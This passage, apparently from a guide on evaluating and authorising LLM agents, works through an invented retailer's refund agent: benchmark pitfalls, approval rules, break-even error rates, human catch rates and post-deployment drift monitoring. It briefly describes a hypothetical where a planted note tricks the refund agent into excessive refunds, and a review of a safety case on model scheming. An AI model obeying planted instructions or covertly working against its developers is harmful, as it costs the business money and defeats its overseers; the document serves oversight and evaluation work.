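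Trading studies show how much a favourable regime can flatter an agent. FINSABER, the testing framework in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reran two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, over two decades and more than 100 stocks, including some that had since left the market. FinMem's designers had reported a 23% return on Microsoft shares over six months. For the same dates, FINSABER found a gain of 13% with the model GPT-4o and a loss of 7% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In the broader tests, simply buying and holding shares did significantly better than either agent. The average Sharpe ratios in rising and falling years were:

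| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The agents were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when they fell. A single average would hide this, and the two faults need different remedies. But the bear-market results probably come from a single year, 2008, so they amount to one sample however many stocks and trading days they cover. FINSABER labels years by the S&P 500, and 2008 was the only calendar year from 2004 to 2023 in which the index fell by at least 20%. In 2022 it fell by about 19%.

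A later study, *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has the same difficulty. It uses ten windows of about 43 trading days in the Chinese stock market between 2024 and 2026, each labelled by regime. Four were nearly flat, only one was a steep rise (24%), and only one was a steady fall (6.5%). Several windows also overlap, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* proposes five minimum standards for testing these systems: no contamination, a list of shares as it stood at the time, several separate test periods, returns after costs, and either several market regimes or deliberate stress tests. None of the systems it surveys meets all five. The best evidence across regimes came from HedgeAgents, whose test covered 2021 to 2023.

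### When the model already knows what happened

Historical market tests are especially prone to contamination, because a model trained on text from 2023 may have read which shares rose that year. In one check by Zhu and colleagues, a model that could see a share's real code recommended buying more of it as a "defensive blue-chip". When the researchers hid the codes but kept the numbers the same, the model made no trades in any of the 25 trials. In another case, its output mentioned a jump in a chipmaker's shares on 18 October, which it couldn't have worked out from the data it was given.

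Testing only on dates after the model's training ended is the simplest remedy, but it leaves a short test period that shrinks again with each new model. Zhu and colleagues instead replaced names and dates with aliases throughout the prompts and tools. To check whether the aliases worked, they asked ten models to identify the stock and date in 200 masked samples. Even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of a week and a half either side of the date, the best model got both right only 1.5% of the time.

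The researchers then ran ten masked agents from January 2024 to April 2026, and five beat the market index. To find out why, they split each return into what the whole market earned, what the agent's preferred style of share earned (such as shares that had recently risen), and what its individual choices added. Qwen3.6-Plus gained an average of 70.3%. The market contributed 41.8 percentage points and style 29.2, while its individual choices lost 0.7. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from its individual choices, by 0.2 points.

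The retailer can similarly compare its agent with a simple rule, such as paying every claim that arrives within the deadline. If the rule gets 97% of requests right and the agent gets 98%, most of the agent's score comes from easy requests.

FINSABER didn't remove contamination, but its main conclusion holds because the agents did worse than buying and holding, even though any memorized prices would have helped them. Passing a contaminated test is weaker evidence, since memorization could explain the result.

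Live tests avoid the problem because nobody has yet written about tomorrow's prices, and *LiveTradeBench* argues for them on this ground. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a continuing live test of four agent designs, run with five language models on shares and cryptocurrency. The agent's design affected the results more than the model did, which is another reason to test the whole configuration. But a live test covers only the regime that occurs while it runs. The retailer could wait until December for new cases, but it needs to know before then whether the agent can handle December's conditions.

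Private refund records are less likely than share prices to be in a model's training data, but they can still influence the agent, for example if staff wrote its instructions after studying last December's mistakes. The retailer should keep those cases out of the replay test.

Simulation can produce conditions that the records lack. The retailer could rerun real November requests with the courier scans delayed by two days. It could also send the agent 2,000 practice requests in one day, timed to match December's evening peak, and see whether staff can keep up with the cases it refers to them. Changing one condition at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but the retailer should repeat each run because the agent's answers vary even under identical conditions. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* accepts stress tests as an alternative to testing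 in several real regimes. That seems too lenient, since designers can include only the problems they think of. Passing a stress test is therefore weak evidence that the agent can handle a real December, though a failure is still a good reason to fix it.

### The November trial

The retailer shadow-runs the new version of its agent on 400 live requests in November, using the configuration it plans to use in December. It fixes the number of each kind of request in advance and chooses the requests at random. Two experienced members of staff decide each one without seeing the agent's proposal, and a third settles any disagreement. The results, all invented, are:

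| Kind of case | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Error rate in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domestic return | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Damaged-goods claim | 60 | 5 | 8.3% | 8% |
| Cross-border return | 40 | 6 | 15% | 10% |
| All | 400 | 13 | 3.25% | 2% |

Damaged goods and cross-border returns make up a quarter of the cases but account for 11 of the 13 errors. The overall error rate is higher than in May, mostly because the mix of cases changed. The old model's error rates, applied to November's mix, would have given 2.9%. The cross-border rate rose from one error in ten cases to six in 40, but a difference this size could easily occur by chance with the same underlying rate.

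## Deciding whether to approve, with a worked case

The reviewer now has an error rate for each kind of request and has to answer the manager who wants the agent to pay refunds unattended. There are five useful answers:

- Approve the plan as asked.
- Approve a narrower scope, such as ordinary returns only.
- Keep a person approving each action.
- Ask for further evidence, and say exactly what.
- Refuse.

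The reviewer can give different answers to different kinds of request. When asking for evidence, the reviewer should specify the kind of case, the number of cases and the result that would decide the question. If the reviewer just asks for more testing, the manager can stop at the first good result.

Human approval is only as reliable as the attention the person gives it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, because users who see many prompts start approving without looking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer mistakes than auditing a sample of actions within tight limits. For refunds, however, an audit finds a wrong payment only after the money has gone.

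### Rules for getting from evidence to a decision

Srivastava's R-BED framework has eight rules for authorising a system. In plain words, they are:

1. An approval names the person who gave it and has a date and an expiry. An expired approval is no approval.
2. It states what would void it and what monitoring would detect that.
3. Nobody may give full approval if tests have refuted an important claim, or if the evidence doesn't yet support an absolute ban. Limits on error rates must predate the test.
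4. Nobody may give full approval while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved.
5. A restricted approval states its scope, size, duration and the people it covers. If a high-consequence claim is refuted or unresolved, the restriction must also block the route to that harm.
6. A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works, and limits on the agent's authority must sit outside the model.
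7. For high-consequence harms, the evidence can't all come from the team that built or runs the agent. The approver can't be the person who evaluated it or the business owner. Any security and privacy goals need their own specialist assessments.
8. The record gives an upper bound on the remaining risk or admits that there is no estimate. Insurance moves a loss to someone else and doesn't count as reducing harm.

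Under the fourth rule, a test that was too small blocks full approval, just as a bad result does. Srivastava calls a consequence high if it is severe or irreversible, even if there is a safeguard against it. The retailer can't recall a refund, so even a wrong payment of £14 counts as a high consequence. An unresolved claim about the politeness of the agent's messages wouldn't block approval, but it would stay on the record as unresolved.

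The fifth rule covers a common compromise, letting a doubtful agent handle a small share of the work. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, a planted note tricked a refund agent into requesting an excessive refund in three of 20 tests. The retailer then added a separate server that checks every payment, and none of 60 forced attempts got through. Srivastava allows a pilot on 5% of requests for 30 days, but only because of the server. Without it, one request in 20 would still reach an agent that a note can trick, and a fraudster could keep trying. He still withholds full approval because nobody has evidence from realistic operation that the agent never completes an unauthorised refund.

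Under another rule from his register of evidence, an approval can't outlast any evidence it depends on. If the test of the retailer's payment limits expires on 20 December, so does the approval, even if the manager asked for the whole month.

Srivastava hasn't tested whether any of this leads to better decisions. He leaves open whether the rules stop approvals that experts consider unsupported without also stopping many they consider sound. He also warns that a record can satisfy all eight rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

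### The break-even error rate

The rules don't tell the retailer what error rate it should tolerate. Comparing the cost of mistakes with the cost of checking gives a starting point. If the agent gets a share *p* of requests wrong and each mistake costs *C*, an unattended request costs *pC* on average. A person who checks every request for a cost of *c* and catches every mistake replaces that with *c*. Unattended action is cheaper when:

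$$pC < c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{c}{C}$$

Suppose a wrong decision in December costs the retailer £60 (a £50 loss plus £10 of staff time to sort it out) and a check costs £2. The break-even error rate is then 2/60, or about 3.3%.

If staff catch only a share *q* of the mistakes, a checked request costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*pC*, and the break-even rate becomes:

$$p < \frac{c}{qC}$$

| Share of mistakes staff catch | Break-even error rate | Cost of a checked request if the agent gets 5% wrong |
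|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3% | £2.00 |
| 80% | 4.2% | £2.60 |
| 40% | 8.3% | £3.80 |

At the same 5% error rate, an unattended request costs £3.00. The break-even rate rises down the table because the same agent is being checked less well. A retailer whose staff catch 40% of mistakes would save 80p a request by dropping the check, but £1.20 a request by improving it so that staff catch 80%.

Even 80% may be optimistic. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the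 tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. This was a small laboratory study of programming, so the retailer shouldn't copy the 39%. It should plant errors and measure how often its own staff catch them before putting a catch rate into the formula.

Better displays may not help much. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

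An agent's accuracy also doesn't show how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 2,000 requests a day and £2 a check, the extra checks would cost the retailer £384 a day.

The break-even formula treats mistakes as separate events, but they can spread. If the refund agent saves a wrong note about a customer, it may get that customer's next request wrong too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a factor *β* for this. If *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is:

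$$a^* = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h}$$

The formula applies when *h* is less than *c* and the answer falls between 0 and 1. If *h* is a third of *c* and *β* is about 1.3, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78%, so people should review about a fifth. If mistakes don't spread, the cheapest policy is always to review everything or nothing. The retailer can't measure *β* well, but the chance that mistakes might spread is a reason to keep reviewing a random sample, even when dropping every check is cheapest under the simple formula.

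### Losses that an average hides

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from each decision into three parts:

$$E[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of requests wrong, a one-hour hold on payments lets staff cancel half of the mistakes, and each remaining mistake costs £60. The expected loss is the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm at this level of automation, times the severity of the harm. That is 0.02 × 0.5 × £60, or 60p a request. Halving the error rate would save 30p, and so would cancelling three-quarters of the mistakes instead of half. Cancelling more mistakes may be easier, since it doesn't require a better agent.

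Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it released software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They treat that loss as the expected loss and work backwards to a 98% chance of failure. A single event can't establish that probability, and their estimates of what better testing or oversight would have saved depend on other assumed figures. But the case shows why an average is a poor guide when the worst outcome could put the company out of business. The loss nearly exhausted Knight's capital, and another firm later acquired the company.

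The same thing could happen in the refund calculation. Suppose each unattended request has a one in 20 million chance of causing a fault that costs £5 million. This adds only 25p to the average cost of a request, so dropping the £2 check still looks sensible. But over December's 62,000 requests, the chance of the fault is about one in 320, and a retailer with £3 million in reserve would not survive it. No affordable test could confirm the one in 20 million rate either, since even 2,995 clean trials leave a rate of almost one in 1,000 possible.

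The break-even formula also needs a price for every harm. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the retailer can't undo it, and any price it puts on the harm will be arbitrary. Srivastava leaves such harms out of the calculation and doesn't let a business benefit outweigh an absolute ban. For severe outcomes, he asks for a stressed loss, which is the loss in a bad but plausible scenario, not weighted by probability. For example, a fault might make the agent pay every request over a long weekend while nobody is watching. The £60,000 daily cap would limit the loss to £180,000 over three days, provided the cap works. The retailer doesn't need to guess how likely that loss is to decide whether it could bear it.

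### What the November results support

The retailer's shadow-run trial in November gave these results (all invented), set against the 3% limit it had fixed in advance:

| Kind of request | Errors | 95% interval for the error rate | Claim of at most 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domestic return | 2 of 300 | 0.1% to 2.4% | Supported |
| Damaged-goods claim | 5 of 60 | 2.8% to 18% | Unresolved |
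| Cross-border return | 6 of 40 | 5.7% to 30% | Refuted |

These intervals are two-sided because the reviewer also wants to know which kinds of request clearly break the limit. Each has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one of the three misses could be as high as 15%. Using 98.3% intervals instead limits that chance to 5%. The upper bound for ordinary returns then rises to 2.8% and the lower bound for cross-border returns falls to about 4.5%, so the verdicts don't change.

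The reviewer can't approve the plan as proposed. With December's expected mix of requests, these error rates average 5.8%, or about 117 wrong decisions a day.

The reviewer can approve the agent to handle ordinary returns alone. It should get about seven of the roughly 1,000 daily returns wrong, or 24 at the upper bound, and both rates are below the 3.3% break-even. Those estimates come from November, and December conditions are different, so the reviewer also relies on a replay of 300 ordinary returns from last December, in which the agent again made two errors, and on a practice day with 2,000 requests and late courier scans.

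Something other than the agent has to decide which requests are ordinary, because the restriction has to work even when the agent is wrong. The retailer sets its payment software to reject the agent's payment if the parcel comes from abroad, or if the customer ticked "damaged" or used words such as "torn" or "broken". Some customers will describe damage in other words, so staff test the filter with 300 varied requests of the excluded kinds. None gets through, which puts the filter's failure rate below about 1%. At that rate, up to ten of the 1,000 excluded requests a day could get through, and the agent would mishandle about one of those ten.

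The decision is harder for damaged-goods claims, where the interval just includes 3% but the agent's observed error rate is 8.3%. More cases of the same kind would probably refute the agent's claimed competence. Having staff approve each proposal wouldn't be enough, because they would have to catch 64% of the agent's mistakes to bring the final error rate down to 3%, and they caught 40% in the earlier test with planted errors. The reviewer therefore asks staff to decide each claim before they see the agent's proposal, and to look again if their decision differs from it.

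The May results suggested that the agent does much better on claims with a photograph, so the reviewer asks for evidence on those. The agent must make no more than four errors on 310 new claims with photographs, chosen at random. If its true error rate on such claims is 1%, it has about an 80% chance of passing. The retailer can't reuse the May claims, because the idea being tested came from them.

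The reviewer refuses approval for cross-border returns outright. If the agent got 15% of 400 returns a day wrong and staff caught 40% of those errors, 36 wrong decisions a day would still get through. The retailer can apply again with a new test once it has improved the agent.

### The approval record

The reviewer then writes the decision down so that someone who wasn't involved can check it. With invented details, the record might read:

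| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may pay ordinary domestic returns unattended. Staff decide damaged-goods claims before seeing its proposals. It has no part in cross-border returns. |
| Scope | Clothes and shoes from the UK website, requests in English, up to 1,000 a day |
| Configuration | September model version, high reasoning effort, instructions version 17, three tools, memory and access route as in the November trial, with a digest of each file |
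| Evidence | November trial, 2 errors in 300 (upper bound 2.4%); replay of last December, 2 in 300; practice day, with every referral answered within four hours; filter test, 0 failures in 300 |
| Limits | £150 a refund, never more than the customer paid, £60,000 a day, all enforced by the payment software; stop switch tried on 26 November |
| Remaining risk | Up to 24 wrong decisions a day; up to £180,000 if a fault goes unnoticed for three days; no estimate for organised fraud |
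| Triggers | Any change to the model, instructions, tools, memory, limits or return policy; any overpayment; any payment on an excluded request |
| Expiry | 20 December, when the test of the payment limits expires |
| Approver | Helen Marsh, finance director, 28 November |

Srivastava would call this a restricted approval. He would probably withhold full approval even for ordinary returns, because the ban on overpayments is absolute and the retailer has no evidence yet from real operation.

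The head of customer service owns the agent and signed the original claim, so someone else has to approve it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that people who build a case for their own system are reasoning towards a conclusion they want and tend to look for evidence that confirms it. A finance director may want the savings too, so the retailer also had its internal auditors, who have no stake in the refund team, test the payment limits and the filter.

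The triggers are useful only if someone is watching for them and has the power to act when one fires.

### Whether the checks are worth their cost

This testing costs money. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent through eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass through one benchmark with an expensive model at more than $2,200, and notes that a team tuning an agent repeats the evaluation after each change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most organisations can't afford to test an agent's multi-step behaviour reliably, and that people must therefore supervise agents while they run.

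Computing for the refund agent's review costs less than staff time. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) report 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that rate, 400 refund cases would cost about $740. Suppose the whole review costs £15,000. In the 20 days before the approval expires, the agent handles 20,000 ordinary returns. Dropping the checks saves £40,000, and at the measured error rate the agent's mistakes cost £8,000, which leaves the retailer £17,000 ahead after the cost of the review. At the upper bound of the error rate, mistakes cost £28,800 and the retailer ends up £3,800 behind, though it could recover that if it renews the approval.

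A shop with 20 refunds a day would save only £640 over the same period, so a £15,000 review wouldn't be worth it. That doesn't justify letting the agent act alone without one, because the shop doesn't know whether its agent gets 0.7% or 15% of requests wrong, and at 15% the mistakes would cost £3,600. Checking all 400 requests by hand costs £800. When the evidence costs more than the automation would save, it usually makes sense to keep a person checking the requests.

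Not every change needs a full review. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three tiers. Small wording edits need only automated tests, a new tool integration also needs a colleague's review, and a new model or an increase in autonomy needs approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner. AWS warns that teams bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, so a light process for small changes helps keep teams from bypassing the strict one for large changes. But the tiers rely on someone correctly judging which edits are small.

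Evidence can also serve more than one agent. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for a platform on which a company builds many agents. If the retailer's refund, delivery and loyalty agents all pay through the same software, it can test the payment limits once for all three. The shared test covers only containment, not whether any of the agents makes good decisions. If the software turns out to be faulty, all three approvals lapse.

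None of these replies settles the question of cost. Srivastava hypothesizes that teams can complete his records at an acceptable cost, but notes that this is untested. Hsu and colleagues plan to stop if Profiles prove expensive to produce or don't help anyone make decisions.

### Careless competitors

Refunds are seldom so urgent that speed matters more than review, though a manager may worry that a rival will have its agent running while the retailer is still testing. The narrower approval already lets the agent handle half of December's requests. A rival that ran the same agent on everything would lose about £7,000 a day through mistakes to save £4,000 in checks. Speed can matter more in other work, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* supports more autonomy when delay itself helps an attacker, as it can in defending computer networks.

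The objection is stronger when the rival doesn't bear the losses from its mistakes. If its agent wrongly refuses refunds, the customers lose the money, and many won't complain. Careful firms can't fix that on their own, so it takes a rule that binds every firm. Hsu and colleagues make a related point about banks. If an agent causes serious harm before the industry has a shared way to assess agents, regulators will probably respond crudely and hold back beneficial uses too.

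### Paperwork in place of judgement

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a file that exists to justify a decision already made (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). There are signs of this problem in AI. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

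*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's written argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers. The reviewers judged the main claim under-specified and couldn't tell which decisions the document was meant to support. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is stricter than the one for research. They also wrote counter-arguments, which they found useful for offsetting the confirmation bias of the people who made the case.

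The retailer can do the same by giving someone a day to argue that the agent should not go live. That person might ask what happens if a customer returns a present and the refund goes to the buyer's card. If the record doesn't cover this, the retailer has found a gap that a completed form would have hidden. A record makes bad judgement easier to spot because it shows what the approver knew and when, though it can't supply the judgement itself.

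### Signs of a failed review

Someone reading an approval afterwards should be suspicious if:

- The team set the error limit, or excluded "unusual" cases, after seeing the results.
- The certificate or test report is for another version, or doesn't name one.
- The report gives a success rate without the number of trials or a breakdown by kind of case.
- The record treats an untested condition as safe, or puts the remaining risk at zero.
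- The only restriction is a percentage of requests.
- The approvers had no written criteria for passing, which AWS lists among common mistakes.
- The approver had already promised the savings to someone.
- Nobody has measured how many mistakes the human checkers catch.
- Nobody has tried the stop switch or the procedure for going back to the old system.
- Nobody involved can name a result that would have led to a refusal.

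Some of these faults are easy to fix. The retailer can try the stop switch this afternoon and ask the vendor for a report on the right version. A limit set after the results were known takes longer to fix, because the retailer has to set a new limit and then test the agent on new cases.

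## Detecting change after approval and withdrawing autonomy

The approval of 28 November lets the agent pay refunds on ordinary domestic returns unattended until 20 December, unless one of the listed triggers occurs first. Those triggers include a new model and a single overpayment, but not a gradual rise in the error rate, so the retailer has to add a trigger for that. Mirto and colleagues point out that ordinary software testing assumes developers establish correctness before release. An agent's behaviour can drift after release as its memory, software and surroundings change, so the retailer has to keep collecting evidence while the agent works.

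### What the retailer can watch

| Signal | Examples for the refund agent | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Mix of requests, length of messages, share of late courier scans | At once | Familiar requests whose right answer has changed |
| The agent's behaviour | Share of requests it refuses or refers, average refund, which tools it uses | At once | Mistakes that look like normal decisions |
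| Outcomes | Audited decisions, complaints, inspections of returned goods | Hours to weeks later | Wrong payments that nobody checks |
| Outside conditions | Return policy, model fingerprint, payment timeouts, staff response times | At once, if someone measures them | Conditions the approval doesn't name |

Outcomes are the best evidence because they show whether the agent's decisions were right. A jump in refusals could mean that the agent has become too strict or that more customers are missing the deadline.

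But outcomes often arrive late. Suppose the warehouse inspects returned goods ten days after the refund (an invented figure, like all those for the retailer). When the approval expires on 20 December, the retailer will have inspection results only for refunds made by 10 December. Complaints can arrive sooner but rarely reveal refunds the agent should have refused.

An audit gives faster and fairer results. The retailer randomly picks 10% of the agent's ordinary requests, including ones the agent refused, and staff decide each one again the same day without seeing the agent's decision. At £2 a check, auditing 100 cases a day costs £4,000 over the 20 days, which comes out of the £17,000 the retailer expected to gain.

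The faster signals can show when to audit more. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) measures how surprising an observation is with a Surprise Index, which is the total probability of everything less likely than what the agent observed. Suppose a delivery robot's model gives a 60% chance of seeing no craters ahead, 30% for one, 8% for two and 2% for three. If the robot sees two, the index is 0.02. That is below the paper's threshold of 0.05, so the robot recalculates its chance of success.

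The researchers tested this in a simulation where the obstacles moved partway through each trip. Over 100 attempts per method, the robot made significantly more deliveries when it reassessed itself after a surprise than when it reassessed only at the start. The retailer could apply the index to the number of referrals each hour if it can forecast that number reasonably well. A surprising number would be a good reason to audit more of that hour's decisions, though it wouldn't show that the agent had got worse.

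### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Some methods estimate accuracy before anyone knows which decisions were right, but each relies on an assumption that a change in conditions can break:

- The retailer can average the agent's confidence. If the agent was 98% confident on average in November and got 98% right, a drop to 95% confidence suggests 95% accuracy. This assumes that the agent's confidence stays calibrated. An agent that hasn't learned of a new return deadline will be as confident as before, and wrong.
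- A second model can decide the same requests, and the retailer can count disagreements. This assumes the two models seldom make the same mistake. Kaddour and colleagues found that models from three companies often agreed and were wrong together.
- The retailer can reweight the November accuracies by December's mix of requests, which assumes that the agent is still as accurate on each kind.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) objects that assumptions about which part of the data has changed are unverifiable and often unrealistic. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, but its symptoms may also change as it mutates. Correcting for only one of these changes would then give the wrong answer.

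Staff can audit a small sample of decisions to correct an error rate estimated by a model. Suppose a second model grades all 1,000 ordinary decisions in a day and marks 15 as wrong, or 1.5%. Staff audit 100 of them and find three mistakes, but the model had marked only one of those 100 as wrong. Its rate in the sample is two percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for the day is 3.5%. This correction is rough because the sample is small, and the model's grades are useful only if they are related to whether decisions are actually wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to monitoring. Its method tests whether a model's average loss since deployment has risen too far above its normal level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm.

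### A running score for audited refunds

The retailer could simply calculate the error rate among the latest 100 audited cases, but a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, makes better use of the data. The retailer first chooses an acceptable error rate, here 1%, and a bad one, here 4%. Each audited case then adds to or subtracts from a running score *S*:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad z_t = \begin{cases} \ln\frac{0.04}{0.01} \approx 1.386 & \text{if the agent was wrong} \\[4pt] \ln\frac{0.96}{0.99} \approx -0.031 & \text{if it was right} \end{cases}$$

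Each *z* is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at a 4% error rate than at 1%. A mistake is four times as likely at 4%, so it adds a lot to the score, while a correct decision is slightly less likely and subtracts a little. The score can't fall below zero, which stops a long run of correct decisions from hiding a later decline.

Suppose the retailer sets the alarm at a score of 4. Three mistakes within eight audited cases will trigger it, and so will four within 54. If the error rate rises to 4%, the average gain per case is:

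$$0.04 \times 1.386 - 0.96 \times 0.0308 \approx 0.026$$

Dividing 4 by the unrounded gain gives about 154 audited cases. At 100 audits a day, the alarm comes after about a day and a half on average. In that time the agent handles 1,540 ordinary requests and gets about 62 wrong, compared with 15 at a 1% error rate. At £60 each, the 62 mistakes cost the retailer about £3,700.

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but more false ones:

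| Threshold | Audited cases before the alarm, at 4% errors | Wrong decisions meanwhile | Average time between false alarms, at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 116 | 46 | 18 days |
| 4 | 154 | 62 | 50 days |
| 5 | 193 | 77 | 141 days |

The delays in the table are slightly too long because the simple division leaves out the floor at zero. With the floor, the average delay for a threshold of 4 is about 137 cases. Over a 20-day approval, a threshold of 3 would produce about one false alarm, while a threshold of 4 would have roughly a one in three chance of producing any.

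Slow audits do more damage than a badly chosen threshold. If staff take three days to finish each audit, the agent handles another 3,000 requests before the alarm and gets 120 of them wrong. Auditing every request would trigger the alarm after about 154 requests and six mistakes, but the retailer would have to keep paying for the £2 check it wanted to drop.

Careless audits can stop the test from working. The score tends to rise only if the recorded error rate is above about 2.2%. If auditors catch 40% of mistakes, as the retailer's staff did with planted errors, a true error rate of 4% is recorded as 1.6%, and the score will usually stay near zero. Even with perfect audits, if the agent's error rate rises only to 3%, it takes about 340 audited cases to trigger the alarm.

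### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a single look at the data. If a manager calculates one each morning and raises the alarm when the whole interval is above 3%, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and over enough days a false alarm becomes likely.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data whose true average never changed. They allowed a 10% chance of error and recalculated an ordinary bound as data arrived. The share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among the planned checks fixes this, but makes the test much worse at detecting real changes.

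Their own method compares two bounds. The first, *U*, is an upper bound on the error rate in the original test. The second, *L*, is a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, constructed so that it holds at every moment with a stated probability. The alarm sounds when:

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is the increase the owner will tolerate. If the true increase stays at or below *ε*, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is below a chosen level, however often someone checks. The method also works with a fixed limit, such as the retailer's 3%, and with audit results that arrive late or in batches.

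The researchers tested the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and set it to detect a ten-point rise in errors. They fed the network clean or distorted digits in batches of 50 and repeated each condition 50 times. Blurring and zigzag lines did no serious harm, but moving the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, even though a person would see this as the mildest distortion. Judging the distortions by eye would therefore have been misleading. In a second experiment with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently did significant harm.

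Averaging over the whole period since deployment delays the detection of a recent decline. Suppose the agent has a 1% error rate over its first 1,000 audited cases and then deteriorates to 4%. The average since deployment won't reach 3% until another 2,000 audited cases, which takes 20 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. This limits the average frequency of false alarms, but one will eventually occur. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected detection delay is shorter when losses rise more. The retailer would therefore detect a serious fault sooner than a mild decline.

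### Harmful and harmless change

If an alarm goes off at every change, people will soon get annoyed and ignore it. New customers, products and phrases appear in December, for example, but the agent may handle many of them well.

A conformal test martingale is a test for any change in the data, and works like a series of bets. For each new case, software calculates how strange it is compared with earlier ones and gives it a rank *p* between 0 and 1, where a low rank means very strange. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that strange cases will keep coming. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by:

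$$1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$$

With *ϵ* at −1, a strange case with a rank of 0.05 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.45, and an ordinary one with a rank of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches £100 is at most 1%. Thirteen cases in a row with a rank of 0.05 would take the gambler past £100 and give the retailer good evidence of a change.

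The ordinary version of this test doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address this by running two tests side by side. One examines only the inputs. If it detects a change, the software gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, and the main test checks whether the model's errors are still normal after that adjustment. The combination of results suggests a cause:

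| Inputs-only test | Main test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | New mix of cases that the model can handle |
| Change | Alarm | Cases too different from the earlier ones |
| No change | Alarm | Same kinds of case, but different right answers |

In one experiment, the researchers changed the mix of people in a survey of medical spending after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's predictions remained as reliable as intended. The ordinary test raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH didn't.

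They also measured how quickly the method detects a change in the right answers. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%, it needed an average of 116 cases on the medical data, 190 on bicycle rentals and 173 on superconductors. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needed 537, 603 and 803. Versions of the two methods that control only the average time between false alarms differed much less, and on bicycle rentals there was almost no difference.

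Prinster and colleagues later corrected a theorem that omitted an assumption. They say the omission doesn't affect their experiments. More important for the retailer, both teams tested models that make single predictions, not agents that take several steps. The main test also needs the correct answers, so WATCH reduces needless alarms but doesn't replace the audit.

### From weaker evidence to less authority

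When an alarm sounds, someone has to decide what the agent may still do. Shutting it down completely is sometimes right, but a problem such as late courier scans might affect only some of its work. In Shajari's framework, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, the response is based on the evidence.

The organisation first sets a ceiling, the most it would ever let the agent do. Valid and applicable evidence supports claims about the agent, such as "decides ordinary returns with at most 3% errors". A policy written in advance states how much authority each set of supported claims justifies. This is the agent's effective authority, and it can never exceed the ceiling. When something changes, the software looks up which evidence depends on it, which claims lose their support, and what the policy then allows.

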